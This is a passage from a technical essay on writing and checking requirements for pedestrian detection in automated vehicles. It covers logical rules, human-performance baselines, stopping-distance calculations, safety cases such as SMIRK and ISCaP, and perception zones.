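- equivariant: F(g(I)) = g′(F(I))

If g shifts the image ten pixels to the right, the label "pedestrian" should stay the same (invariance), and the bounding box should also move ten pixels to the right (equivariance).

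A detector that never outputs anything satisfies every invariant, because F(g(I)) and F(I) are both empty, so a team also needs labelled tests or a sufficient condition. Invariants also need a limit on the total change to the image. If a one-pixel shift never changes the label, a thousand such shifts can't change it either, even after the pedestrian has left the image.

Salay and Czarnecki list three more kinds of rule. The exceptions in the table are added here.

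| Kind of rule | Their example | Possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A pedestrian cannot be in a store window, where a figure may be a mannequin | A woman seen through the glass of a corner shop as she walks past its far side |
| Pattern | Any pedestrian's image must fit a given outline | A man carrying a mattress |
| Probability | Pedestrians' heights follow a known distribution | A school outing |

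A probability rule can reveal a problem with a whole dataset, though it can't show that a single output is wrong. If 15% of the people on a city's streets are shorter than 1.40 m but only 1% of the labelled people are, the labels probably leave out many children.

Rules can also conflict. Moving a figure within the image should not change its label, but the context rule excludes the figure if it ends up behind a shop window.

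### The grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki also write their sufficient condition in logic. It is met, roughly, when the image contains two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, and these parts are connected. The formula omits the standing posture, so a man lying in the road would meet it too.

To apply the formula, software first has to find the legs. But nobody has a complete definition of "leg" either, and a long skirt, a prosthesis or a pram in front of the body makes legs as hard to recognise as pedestrians. The rule defines "pedestrian" in terms of several other concepts that nobody can fully specify. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

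They suggest using a specification language closer to the sensor data, such as a wire-frame model of the body. Deformable part models, an older detection method, represent a pedestrian as parts in a flexible arrangement. Developers still train these models partly on examples, but a person can inspect the result.

Height is easier to check, because lidar can measure it without classifying the object. The software only has to separate the object from its surroundings, which can fail when a person stands under a low branch. A height rule is less informative, though, because it excludes lampposts but can't confirm that an object is a pedestrian.

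Vision-language models offer a partial way around the problem because they can score how strongly an image matches a word. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses such scores in a rule language. One rule requires that whenever a classifier outputs "truck", wheels are more strongly present in the image than ears. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs* (2025) translates a vision model's internal representation into that of a vision-language model, so engineers can examine it through similar concepts. Developers can write rules in ordinary words, but "wheels" means whatever the vision-language model learned to associate with the word, so the model's mistakes carry over into the rule.

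### Using a rule from data collection to driving

Salay and Czarnecki want developers to apply partial specifications throughout development. When checking data, for example, a team can look for labels that break the height rule. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a "pedestrian" box 200 pixels tall around an object 30 m away implies a height of 6 m, so either the label or the distance is wrong. Developers can also use rules to create new data. If snow should not change a label, they can add artificial snow to labelled images and keep the labels.

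During training, developers can penalize outputs that break a rule by adding a term to the loss, the error score that training reduces. After training, engineers can try to prove that the network never breaks the rule, or search for inputs that make it do so. On the road, a separate monitor can check each output and trigger a safe response if it finds a violation.

### Treating every object under 8 feet as a pedestrian

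Salay and Czarnecki also use the height rule as a fallback. If the trained detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, a simple program counts the object as a pedestrian if it is under 8 feet tall. This fallback is cautious because a planner allows for unpredictable movement by objects classified as pedestrians.

The table shows an example in which the fallback applies to any object the detector is unsure about. There are 100 objects near a road, 20 of them pedestrians. Of the other 80, 70 are under 8 feet tall. The detector is confident and correct about 85 objects, including 14 pedestrians. It is unsure about the other 15: six pedestrians, seven low objects such as bins and shrubs, and two tall ones.

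| What counts as a pedestrian | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only confident detections | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Also unsure objects under 8 feet | 1.00 | 7 | 0.74 |
| Also all unsure objects | 1.00 | 9 | 0.69 |
| Every object under 8 feet | 1.00 | 70 | 0.22 |

Most of the benefit comes from treating unsure objects as pedestrians, since the height rule removes only two of the nine false alarms. If the seven low objects that still cause false alarms stand along a kilometre of street, the car may slow down about every 140 m for a bin or a shrub. Salay and Czarnecki consider it unrealistic to apply the rule to all objects, and most cars are also under 8 feet tall.

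The fallback doesn't help when the detector is confidently wrong. It also needs an object to measure, so another method, such as the lidar routine that picks out anything protruding from the ground, has to find objects that the detector misses. The software in the Tempe crash had found the woman but kept changing her class. A fallback that treated repeated changes as low confidence could have kept her in the pedestrian class, and the software could then have predicted her path from her observed speed.

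Two other designs in the report arrange the conventional and trained parts differently. In a gated architecture, the rule comes first and the trained model handles only what the rule leaves open. This saves work, but the model can't correct the rule's errors, such as excluding a performer on stilts. A safety envelope builds on Salay and Czarnecki's obstacle requirement. A conventional obstacle detector alone supplies the safety-critical output, and the trained model improves the driving within the limits that output sets.

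### Training detectors with logical rules

In *ROAD-R* (2022), Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues tested whether detectors learn such rules from data alone. They attached 243 logical rules to a driving dataset. One is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time. According to *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023), there is no rule that pedestrians cross at crossings, because people don't always do so.

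The predictions of six leading models broke the rules more than 90% of the time. Giunchiglia and colleagues showed that using the rules could improve performance and guarantee compliance. The labels may need checking too. *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs* reports that every rule holds for every labelled box, but *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) reports that the training data breaks some of them, for example where it labels vehicles as both incoming and outgoing.

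A layer at the end of the network can guarantee compliance with a rule by removing the combinations of outputs that the rule forbids. Suppose the rule is that any figure pushing an object is a pedestrian, and the network gives a figure a probability of 0.4 of being a pedestrian and 0.7 of pushing something. If the two estimates are independent, the forbidden combination, "pushing but not a pedestrian", has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The layer sets this to zero and divides the probabilities of the other three combinations by their sum, 0.58. The probability of "pedestrian" rises from 0.40 to 0.69, and that of "pushing" falls from 0.70 to 0.48.

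The layer guarantees that the outputs are consistent, but not that they are correct. If a recovery truck pushes a broken-down car, the network can output "pedestrian" or "not pushing", but it can't output the correct combination of "pushing" and "not pedestrian".

Writing hundreds of rules takes expert time. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open-weight language models with about 8 to 117 billion parameters could translate written descriptions into formulas for such layers. On most of the 18 tasks, the formulas from the best model, gpt-oss-120b, allowed exactly the same outputs as the experts' formulas.

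The task adapted from ROAD-R was harder. With the experts' formula, the predictor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.31. The score was 0.09 lower with gpt-oss-120b's formula, and two smaller models didn't produce a usable formula. The models also received a complete list of variables and their meanings, because identifying the right symbols is a separate difficulty. The experiment therefore doesn't test grounding.

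Bortolotti and colleagues also found that overly permissive formulas did little harm, because the network could still learn from data which outputs to avoid. An overly strict formula is more dangerous. If developers required pedestrians to have two legs, a network with this layer could never label a woman with one leg a pedestrian, however many examples it trained on.

A network can also satisfy the rules while confusing the concepts they refer to. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes this problem as "reasoning shortcuts". Suppose a rule requires a car to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and the training labels show only whether to stop. A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights still gets every stopping decision right, but the confusion causes errors when someone uses its pedestrian output for another purpose.

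Developers can also penalize rule violations during training instead of making the rules hard limits. The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes MOD-CL, a detector that gives one box several labels, such as "pedestrian" and "moving", and trains with a loss that takes the rules into account. Another method in the survey reduces the memory needed for complex rules from over 100 GiB to under 25 GiB. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025), a proposal to combine logical reasoning with object detection, lists real-time computing and building datasets as its main challenges.

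### Monitoring rules over time

Some errors appear only across several images. The research project *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* requires software that classes an object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 to keep doing so, with a probability above 0.6, for the next five frames. In the project's example, the cyclist is missing from frames 84 and 85. A relaxed version also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was, to allow for a cyclist who gets off to walk.

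*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that use images to check rules about past events, with a statistical guarantee. Developers can train and calibrate a monitor once and use it for a family of rules. The researchers compared two designs on a benchmark with a pedestrian at a crossroads. One design predicts only current values and reconstructs the history from them, and it gave tighter bounds over short periods. The other predicts how well each basic rule holds over time, and its bounds were up to four times tighter over long periods.

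In both examples, someone had to choose the quantities to monitor. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoids hand-made symbols by applying the rules directly to a network's internal representation of the scene. The tests involved robots handling objects, so they don't show how well this works in traffic.

### How much fog excuses a miss

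A requirement that fog should not change a detector's output has to state how much fog, because a detector can't be expected to find a pedestrian whom the fog hides completely. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) bases this limit on human performance. If a change to an image doesn't affect what people recognise, it shouldn't affect what the software recognises. The software's output must always stay the same under changes that people can't see. For visible changes, developers have to justify this requirement separately for each type of change.

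One test of the idea added random noise to a street image. According to a formula that predicts whether people can see a distortion, noise with a variance of up to 0.067 is invisible. At a variance of only 0.001, the detector YOLOv4 labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car it had missed in the original image.

The paper doesn't state the brightness scale. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 means a standard deviation of about 0.26, a quarter of the full range, which anyone would notice. A formula for visibility therefore needs to be checked against what people notice.

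Two years later, the group ran that experiment and reported it in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022). About 2,000 online participants looked at images for 200 milliseconds each and chose "car" or "not car". Each image was altered in one of eight ways, including frost, blur and lower contrast. Five people judged each image, for a total of 80,000 answers.

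The researchers needed one scale for all these changes, because the same increase in brightness can ruin a bright photograph and improve a dark one. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives:

visual change = 1 − VIF

The value is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image, and 1 if no visual information is left. For each type of change, the researchers found the point on this scale where people's performance became significantly worse. This gave limits for two requirements:

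- Correctness preserved: up to the limit, accuracy on changed images is at least as high as on the originals.
- Prediction preserved: up to the limit, the software keeps its original answer at least as often as it does after a minimal change.

The second requirement can be checked without correct labels. Hu and colleagues show how the two requirements differ using three images and six brightness-altered versions. The classifier ResNet50 was right on one of the three originals and two of the six altered images, so its accuracy stayed at one third and it met the first requirement. But it kept its original answer on only five of the six, compared with all three of the least altered, so it failed the second. A classifier can therefore meet the first requirement with poor accuracy, or the second while being consistently wrong.

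The table compares limits for two image collections: ImageNet, which contains ordinary photographs, and CIFAR-10, whose images have much lower resolution.

| Change | ImageNet, correctness | ImageNet, prediction | CIFAR-10, correctness | CIFAR-10, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
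| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The limits don't carry over from one collection to the other. A team that wants a fog limit for pedestrians can't use the frost limit for cars and would have to repeat the experiment with fog, pedestrians and images from its own cameras.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some failures were large, such as one model's fall in accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3% on CIFAR-10 when the contrast changed, and others were tiny, such as ResNet50's fall from 99.5% to 99.1% on ImageNet under noise. Even a model that loses no accuracy would fail the test about 95% of the time, because it has to perform measurably better on changed images to rule out a loss.

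In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment to 7,718 people, 14 types of change and 16 classes of object. They compared people with 21 models over the whole range of visual change. No model matched human accuracy throughout, and the gap was largest for blur. But under one type of noise, the best three models were more accurate than people once visual change exceeded 0.85. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may have changed.

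People responded similarly to four types of noise, but the models did not. A team can therefore use the same human limit for similar types of noise, but it has to test the software on each type. Additional training on about 12,000 images raised a standard ResNet-50's average accuracy under one type of blur from 0.53 to 0.69.

A requirement based on visual change works in the laboratory but not on the road, because the formula compares an image with its undistorted original, and a car in fog has no clear version of the scene. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) estimates from a single image how a given detector will perform at each confidence cut-off. A car could use such an estimate to slow down when its detector is likely to miss people, whether or not a human driver would miss them too.

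Testers can also compare successive video frames, which usually look almost the same to people. In *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Thiruvathukal (2022) measured how consistent detectors were from frame to frame. Simple corrections such as sharpening improved consistency by up to 5.1% without reducing accuracy.

### Judging software against people who do the task

Hu and colleagues ask whether software tolerates the same changes as people, while Berry proposes comparing the overall performance of the two. A team of experts first builds a reference set of correct answers. The humanly achievable recall and precision are the averages of the experts' individual scores against that set. If an AI does not at least match both, people should keep doing the task, especially when lives depend on it.

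Berry gives the example of an AI that finds images containing stop signs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images contain one, and the AI returns 400 images, 190 of which do. Its recall is 95% and its precision is 47.5%. If developers use the output to prepare training data, the low precision matters little, since a person can remove the false positives by checking 400 images instead of 1,000.

In a moving car, nobody has time to check the system's output, and frequent unnecessary stops could cause rear-end collisions. A requirement must therefore include the measures, their acceptable values and the context of use. Berry admits that engineers still need judgement, for example when one measure narrowly misses its threshold and the others exceed theirs.

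An AI can match human recall and precision and still cause more accidents than a person, though Berry argues otherwise. If humans and a detector each miss 10 of 1,000 pedestrians, their recall is the same. But the detector is much more dangerous if three of the pedestrians it misses are directly in front of the car, while humans mostly miss distant ones on the pavement.

### Where people are a poor reference

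The human reference also depends on a shared definition, and annotators often disagree about borderline cases. Suppose the reference set contains 100 pedestrians, including 10 people on scooters. Two experts find 98 of the 100. A third is equally careful but doesn't count scooter riders, and finds 88. The disagreement about scooters lowers the average recall to 94.7%, so a detector that misses five people walking in plain view would pass with 95%. The team can avoid this by settling the definition first, then calculating human recall only for clear cases.

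People also miss things, and how many they miss depends on the test. Hu and colleagues showed each image for 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with software fair. Their limits describe an average online participant. An attentive driver approaching a crossing can look for several seconds and see the pedestrian move, so a requirement based on these limits may let software miss someone the driver would have seen. A distracted driver, though, may do worse than the participants.

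A perception system sometimes needs to be better than people. At night, a driver may be unable to see a woman in a dark coat 80 m ahead, but lidar, which provides its own light, may detect her. A limit based on human vision would allow a miss that the car's sensors could have prevented. Errors can also recur across a fleet, because every car with the same software is likely to miss the same kind of person.

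Human performance is therefore more useful as a minimum than as a target. Hu and colleagues describe it as the least that users can expect. It may be excusable for the camera to miss someone a human could not see either, but the woman in the fog is still in danger, so the car has to slow down, rely on another sensor or stop driving.

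## From a hazard to a number the detector must meet

Human performance can set a minimum for a detector, but the car's speed and brakes determine how far ahead the detector has to find a pedestrian. Engineers therefore start from a hazard, such as braking too late for someone in the road, and work back to what the detector must achieve. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, found little work that does this systematically and keeps a traceable link from the vehicle to the trained component.

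### The distance the car needs

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 m every second. Suppose its software and brakes take 0.5 s to react, and it then slows at 6 m/s²:

- reaction: 13.9 × 0.5 ≈ 7 m
- braking: 13.9² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 16 m
- total: about 23 m

A detector that starts looking for a pedestrian at 23 m has one chance to find her. If it must be able to detect her from 50 m, the car takes about 1.9 s to cover the extra 27 m, which gives the detector 19 images at ten images a second.

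The result depends heavily on the assumptions. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the car needs 31 m to stop, and the detector has 13 images. At 70 km/h on a dry road, the car needs 41 m, and the detector has four. If a woman steps off the kerb 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road, the car has 7 m to spare, so the detector has half a second, or five images, even if it can find pedestrians at 50 m.

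### Why recall per image is not enough

A detector with a recall of 0.9 misses, on average, 10% of the pedestrians in each image. The chance that it misses the woman in all five images depends on how those misses are spread among people. The table shows three detectors with the same recall.

| How the misses are spread | Chance of five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| Every pedestrian has a 10% chance of being missed in each image, independently | 0.00001 |
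| The detector always misses 5% of pedestrians, and misses the others independently in 5.3% of images | 0.05 |
| The detector always misses 10% of pedestrians and never misses the others | 0.1 |

Misses in successive images usually have a common cause, such as a dark coat or a parked van, so 0.00001 is too optimistic. A faster camera doesn't solve this. At 30 images a second, the detector has 15 images in which to find the woman, but if her coat is the problem, it will probably miss her in all of them. A requirement therefore has to limit misses over a sequence of images, and the test data has to contain sequences.

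### A pedestrian crossing in Britain

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start from the requirement that a car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They limit the ODD to British roads in daylight and assume that people cross only at the crossing. They then set three figures for the detector:

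- When the car is 50 m from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to it.
- It must not miss a pedestrian in more than one of every five images.
- It must place each pedestrian within 50 cm of their actual position.

The 50 m comes partly from physics. Gauerhof and colleagues assume a top speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking on a damp road, which slows the car by about 20 km/h every second. The car then stops in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, so it travels 25 m. The paper doesn't explain the other 25 m. A car that didn't slow down would cover exactly 50 m in three seconds, so the figure may be a mistake. The extra distance is still useful because it gives the detector 1.5 s at 60 km/h, or 45 images from a camera that records 30 a second. But an engineer who doesn't know what the margin is for can't tell whether it is safe to reduce it.

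The researchers set the other two figures by judgement. They allow one miss in five because the software that receives the detections ignores changes that last for a single image, and they consider 50 cm a sufficient safety margin.

They also judge that only people within 1 m of the crossing are close to it. Someone 4 m away who walks towards it at 1.4 m/s comes within 1 m about 2.1 s later. In that time a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 36 of the 50 m and can't stop comfortably in the remaining 14 m.

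The paper doesn't define "pedestrian". The closest it comes is requiring that the data show pedestrians "of a type that may use crossings on UK roads". That requirement was enough to expose gaps in JAAD, a public dataset of street videos from North America and Eastern Europe. The videos include children and a man pushing a buggy, but no people with disabilities and nobody running.

Testing could not confirm the three figures. The detector's log-average miss rate was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7 m adult 50 m away would appear 34 pixels tall, so these results may be weak evidence of how the detector performs at the required distance. Gauerhof and colleagues also lacked the software to check the one-in-five rule. They concluded that a public dataset was not enough to meet their requirements.

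### An emergency brake in a simulator

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its safety case, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, adapts the requirements for the British crossing to country roads with a 70 km/h speed limit, in clear daytime weather, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York process for building safety cases for machine-learning components.

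The team identified two hazards. The car could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake hard for something that isn't one (ghost braking). A driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can't counteract ghost braking, so the detector needs a strict limit on false positives as well as misses.

The detector has to work whenever radar shows that the car will reach an object in less than four seconds. The team took this figure from an earlier emergency-braking design and checked it against braking distances. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 m in four seconds, which probably explains the 80 m in the table, although the team doesn't derive it in the safety case. The team tested the detector on simulated people it had kept out of training.

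| Requirement | Source of the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 93% accuracy within 80 m | An example in the AMLAS guidance | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | Inspired by an earlier study | 3.2% |
| False positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | Inspired by the same study | 0.015% |
| No more than one miss in 99% of five-image sequences within 80 m | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues | 97.7% |
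| Position within 50 cm | Gauerhof and colleagues | Largest error 12.8 cm |
| At least ten images a second | Faster processing would hardly shorten the stopping distance | Slowest image took 0.05 s |

The team checked some of the borrowed figures in the simulator, but that doesn't show 93% is safe enough on a road. The accuracy figure also understates the detector's performance, because the safety case divides by all 158,066 images, including 5,880 that contain no pedestrian. Without those, recall is 98%.

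The system fails the requirement for five-image sequences, which allows no more than 1% of them to contain more than one miss. The system's rate is 2.3%, which passes only under the 3% limit used in the safety case's results table. The cause seems to be a second network that rejects objects that don't resemble the training data. Without it, only 0.13% of sequences contain more than one miss, but false positives rise to 0.21%, twice the permitted rate.

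These results also show that misses were correlated. The full system missed 2% of pedestrians within 80 m. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of sequences would contain more than one miss, but the actual share was six times as high. One likely reason is a rule that makes the system keep rejecting an object once the second network has rejected it.

In this safety case, "pedestrian" means eight upright figures from the simulator's catalogue: six adults in various clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. The requirements explicitly exclude people sitting or lying on the road, so they don't cover someone who has fallen in front of the car.

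In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, the system detected the person at the first opportunity every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away while it was travelling at 58 km/h. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 m ahead of the car while it was travelling at 40 km/h. A better detector would not have prevented either collision. To cover such cases, the requirement would have to limit the car's speed wherever someone could appear that close.

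### Arguing over patterns of misses

Neither team calculated how often its figures would allow a crash. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose a template for doing so, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It is built around hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For each pattern, the developer multiplies three upper limits:

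chance of a crash ≤ (chance of a crash, given the errors) × (chance of the errors, given the situation) × (chance of the situation)

The total limit is the sum of the limits for all patterns plus an allowance for hazards that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues suggest basing the allowance on a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. This assumes that automated vehicles crash in the same situations as human drivers.

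Their example is a stopped car ahead of an automated vehicle travelling at 40 km/h. The vehicle uses PointPillars, a lidar detector from 2019, at ten images a second. Its tracker keeps following an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Simulations showed that the vehicle could then crash if it stopped braking for another 0.48 s, or five images. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses. Since the approach lasts at most 55 images, the chance of the errors is the chance of at least 14 misses in 55:

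Σ (from *k* = 14 to 55) C(55, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

Here *p* is the chance of missing the stopped car in one image, and C(55, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 55. The formula counts every set of 14 misses, including harmless ones spread over the whole approach, so it is conservative.

Salay and colleagues estimated *p* separately for crowded scenes, which have more than ten objects within 40 m, and for all others.

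| | Crowded | Not crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 67 | 1,479 |
| Measured miss rate | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Upper limit with 99% confidence | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses | 0.00206 | 0.0000115 |
| Largest plausible share of scenes | 4.3% | 97.3% |

Weighting the two chances by their shares gives about 0.0001 per stopped car. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car every 500 m and, cautiously, a crash whenever 14 misses occur. This gives an upper limit on the crash rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per image, or one crash in about 126 hours (5,000 km) at 36,000 images an hour. That limit is far above the goal of one collision per billion hours that some companies start from.

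Crowded scenes account for 89% of the limit, although the detector did slightly better in them. The test included only 67 crowded images, so the measured rate for them is very uncertain. If 1,479 crowded images had produced the same 4.5% rate, the overall limit would be about nine times lower with the same detector. A developer can therefore use the template to decide which test data to collect next.

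The calculation assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector never recognised one stopped car in a thousand, the chance of the errors would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0011. Some researchers instead try to prove limits for the whole control loop, or count only errors that would change what the vehicle does.

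### Turning failures into excluded conditions

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the template to a camera-based detector, YOLOv5, on BDD100K images. They used the same stopped-car situation, with a track lost after nine missed images and a crash after five more. They also trained a monitor that uses conditions such as weather, type of street, time of day, brightness and contrast to predict whether the detector would fail. The monitor consists of fuzzy rules, which compare an image with typical examples and allow partial matches.

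The monitor grouped the images into ten clusters and linked two of the clusters to unreliable detection. In one, the typical image shows a city street on a clear night, with low brightness and contrast. In the other, it shows a city street on an overcast day. Salvi and colleagues listed both as excluded conditions in the ODD, using the ISO 34503 format. A person can read these exclusions and object to them, which is hard to do with a neural network's weights.

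The exclusions are very specific, though. The night-time exclusion applies to clear nights on city streets with brightness 18.167, contrast score 2.18 and clearness score 0.12. Someone still has to decide how close to these values an image must be before the rule applies. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that one typical image may represent its cluster poorly.

Removing difficult conditions from the ODD raises the detector's score, much as deleting ambiguous pedestrians from a test set does. Removing those conditions is legitimate only if the car stops driving itself when they occur. The study assumes that a separate monitor ensures this.

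Salvi and colleagues' safety calculation is much weaker than the original one. Their limit is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per image, over 2,000 times the limit in the 2021 example. They multiply the rate of stopped cars by an error rate of 0.23 for single images and don't calculate the chance of 14 misses. Taken literally, their limit allows a crash for about one in four stopped cars. Their later test found hazardous misses in only about 0.5% of images, and they don't reconcile the two figures. They leave it to a safety expert to judge whether the limit is acceptable.

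In that test, the fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous misses. A neural network caught most of them but raised false alarms on 77% of the images, compared with 3% for the fuzzy monitor. The study therefore supports the claim that clusters can help people write an ODD more strongly than the claim that the monitor makes a car safer.

### What the standards ask for

The figures in these examples don't come from any ISO standard. In ISO 21448, ISO (2022) asks developers to specify acceptance criteria for residual risk, the risk that remains after they have improved the system, and to evaluate the risk from hazardous scenarios they haven't identified. According to *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance*, developers often express a criterion as an acceptable number of deaths, injuries or cases of property damage over a certain number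 of hours or miles.

*Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) describes a validation target as the amount of testing needed to show that the system meets the criterion. For example, if the criterion is one injury per million hours, the target could be three million hours without an injury. A system that only just met the criterion would have about a 5% chance of passing that test. A thousand cars driving day and night would need about four months to complete it.

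Such a criterion applies to the whole vehicle. For the trained component, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers how to limit inadequate outputs, how to choose metrics and thresholds, and the role of numerical targets and qualitative arguments in a safety case. Developers still have to justify their own figures. Gauerhof notes in her dissertation, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (2023), that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 don't explicitly state how to make trained functions safe.

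### The same figure with wheelchair users

All these figures depend on who counts as a pedestrian. SMIRK's safety case reports that the system missed pedestrians in 2,927 of the 92,592 images where they were within 50 m, or 3.2%, well below the limit of 7%. None of its simulated people uses a wheelchair. Suppose the team added 10,000 images of wheelchair users, roughly the one-in-ten share that Peng and colleagues' example card requires, and the system missed half of them. It would then miss 7,927 of 102,592, or 7.7%, which is over the limit.

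Only the figures that count people would change. The stopping distance would still be 23 m at 50 km/h, because it doesn't depend on whom the car is stopping for.

A small group of pedestrians can have little effect on recall but a large effect on risk. Suppose a detector has a 10% chance of missing a person on foot in each image, independently of the other images, and always misses wheelchair users, who make up one in 200 pedestrians. Counting wheelchair users lowers its recall only from 0.9 to 0.896, but raises the chance that it misses a pedestrian in five consecutive images from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 200. If the team defines pedestrians as people on foot, the reported chance goes back to 1 in 100,000, but the car is just as likely to hit a wheelchair user.

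## Judging perception errors by their effect on the planner

A car that hits a wheelchair user has failed to brake or steer in time, whatever category the test report puts her in. Some researchers therefore judge a perception error by its effect on the car's driving. On this view, an error matters for safety only if it could make the planner choose a more dangerous action. In Czarnecki and Salay's example, a car needs to perceive slight road roughness only for comfort, but it needs to perceive a big pothole for safety.

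### Which objects the car has to detect

The simplest version tests perception only on objects that could matter. Suppose a car needs 2.8 s and 23 m to stop from 50 km/h. Someone running at 4 m/s covers about 11 m in that time. If the car brakes now, it can't hit anyone who is more than 23 m ahead or more than 11 m to the side of its path. The remaining area is a perception zone.

Suppose a test set contains 100 people, 30 of them in the zone, and a detector misses ten. Its overall recall is 0.9 wherever the missed people are, but its recall in the zone is 0.93 if two of them are in the zone and 0.67 if all ten are.

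The size of the zone depends on the type of road user. A cyclist at 7 m/s covers about 20 m in 2.8 s, so the zone for cyclists extends almost twice as far to each side as the zone for pedestrians. Testers therefore still need labels that distinguish cyclists from pedestrians, or they have to use the larger zone for everyone.

Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, calculate the zones in which a detector must find objects, allowing for the car and the other road user responding to each other. They use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to find the combinations of positions and speeds from which the other road user could cause a collision however well the car responded. This worst-case assumption makes the zones larger than necessary, so the detector has to find more objects. A follow-up, *Refining Obstacle Perception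 Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, divides the zones by manoeuvre to make them smaller.

*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko et al., 2024) uses a map to limit where the car can go, assuming that it stays in its lane. The resulting zone could leave out a person in the next lane, whom the car would need to detect before swerving around a child.

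Mori, Storms and Peters (2023), in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, call an object relevant if it can change the set of trajectories open to the car. They worked out formulas for several motorway situations. A vehicle ahead is relevant if the gap to it, after subtracting the vehicles' sizes, is no larger than

v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2a

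Here v₁ is the car's speed, v₂ is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and t is the car's reaction time, 1.5 s. The value a is the strongest acceleration or braking that the tyres' grip allows, 10 m/s², and b is the braking the car can guarantee, 7 m/s². For a car at 130 km/h behind a lorry at 80 km/h, the result is about 227 m.

The formula assumes that the car accelerates at 10 m/s² throughout its reaction time, which would take it to 184 km/h before it brakes. Hardly any car can accelerate that hard, but Mori and colleagues would rather include an irrelevant object than exclude a relevant one. Vehicles behind the car can be relevant too, because German law forbids drivers from impeding others unnecessarily.

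Mori and colleagues applied the formulas to 348,000 bounding boxes from highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. Vehicles ahead were relevant up to about 250 m away, and those in other situations up to about 400 m. The recorded stretches are only about 420 m long, so the data could hardly show longer distances. The paper reports these distances but not the share of objects the method excludes, which may be small on a motorway. The researchers left for future work a test of whether prediction software makes worse predictions when given only the relevant objects than when given all of them.

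### A rule for safe distance

A zone selects the objects to score, but the test also needs a rule for safe driving to determine which errors about those objects are dangerous. The best-known rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye and Intel introduced. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains its five informal principles: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

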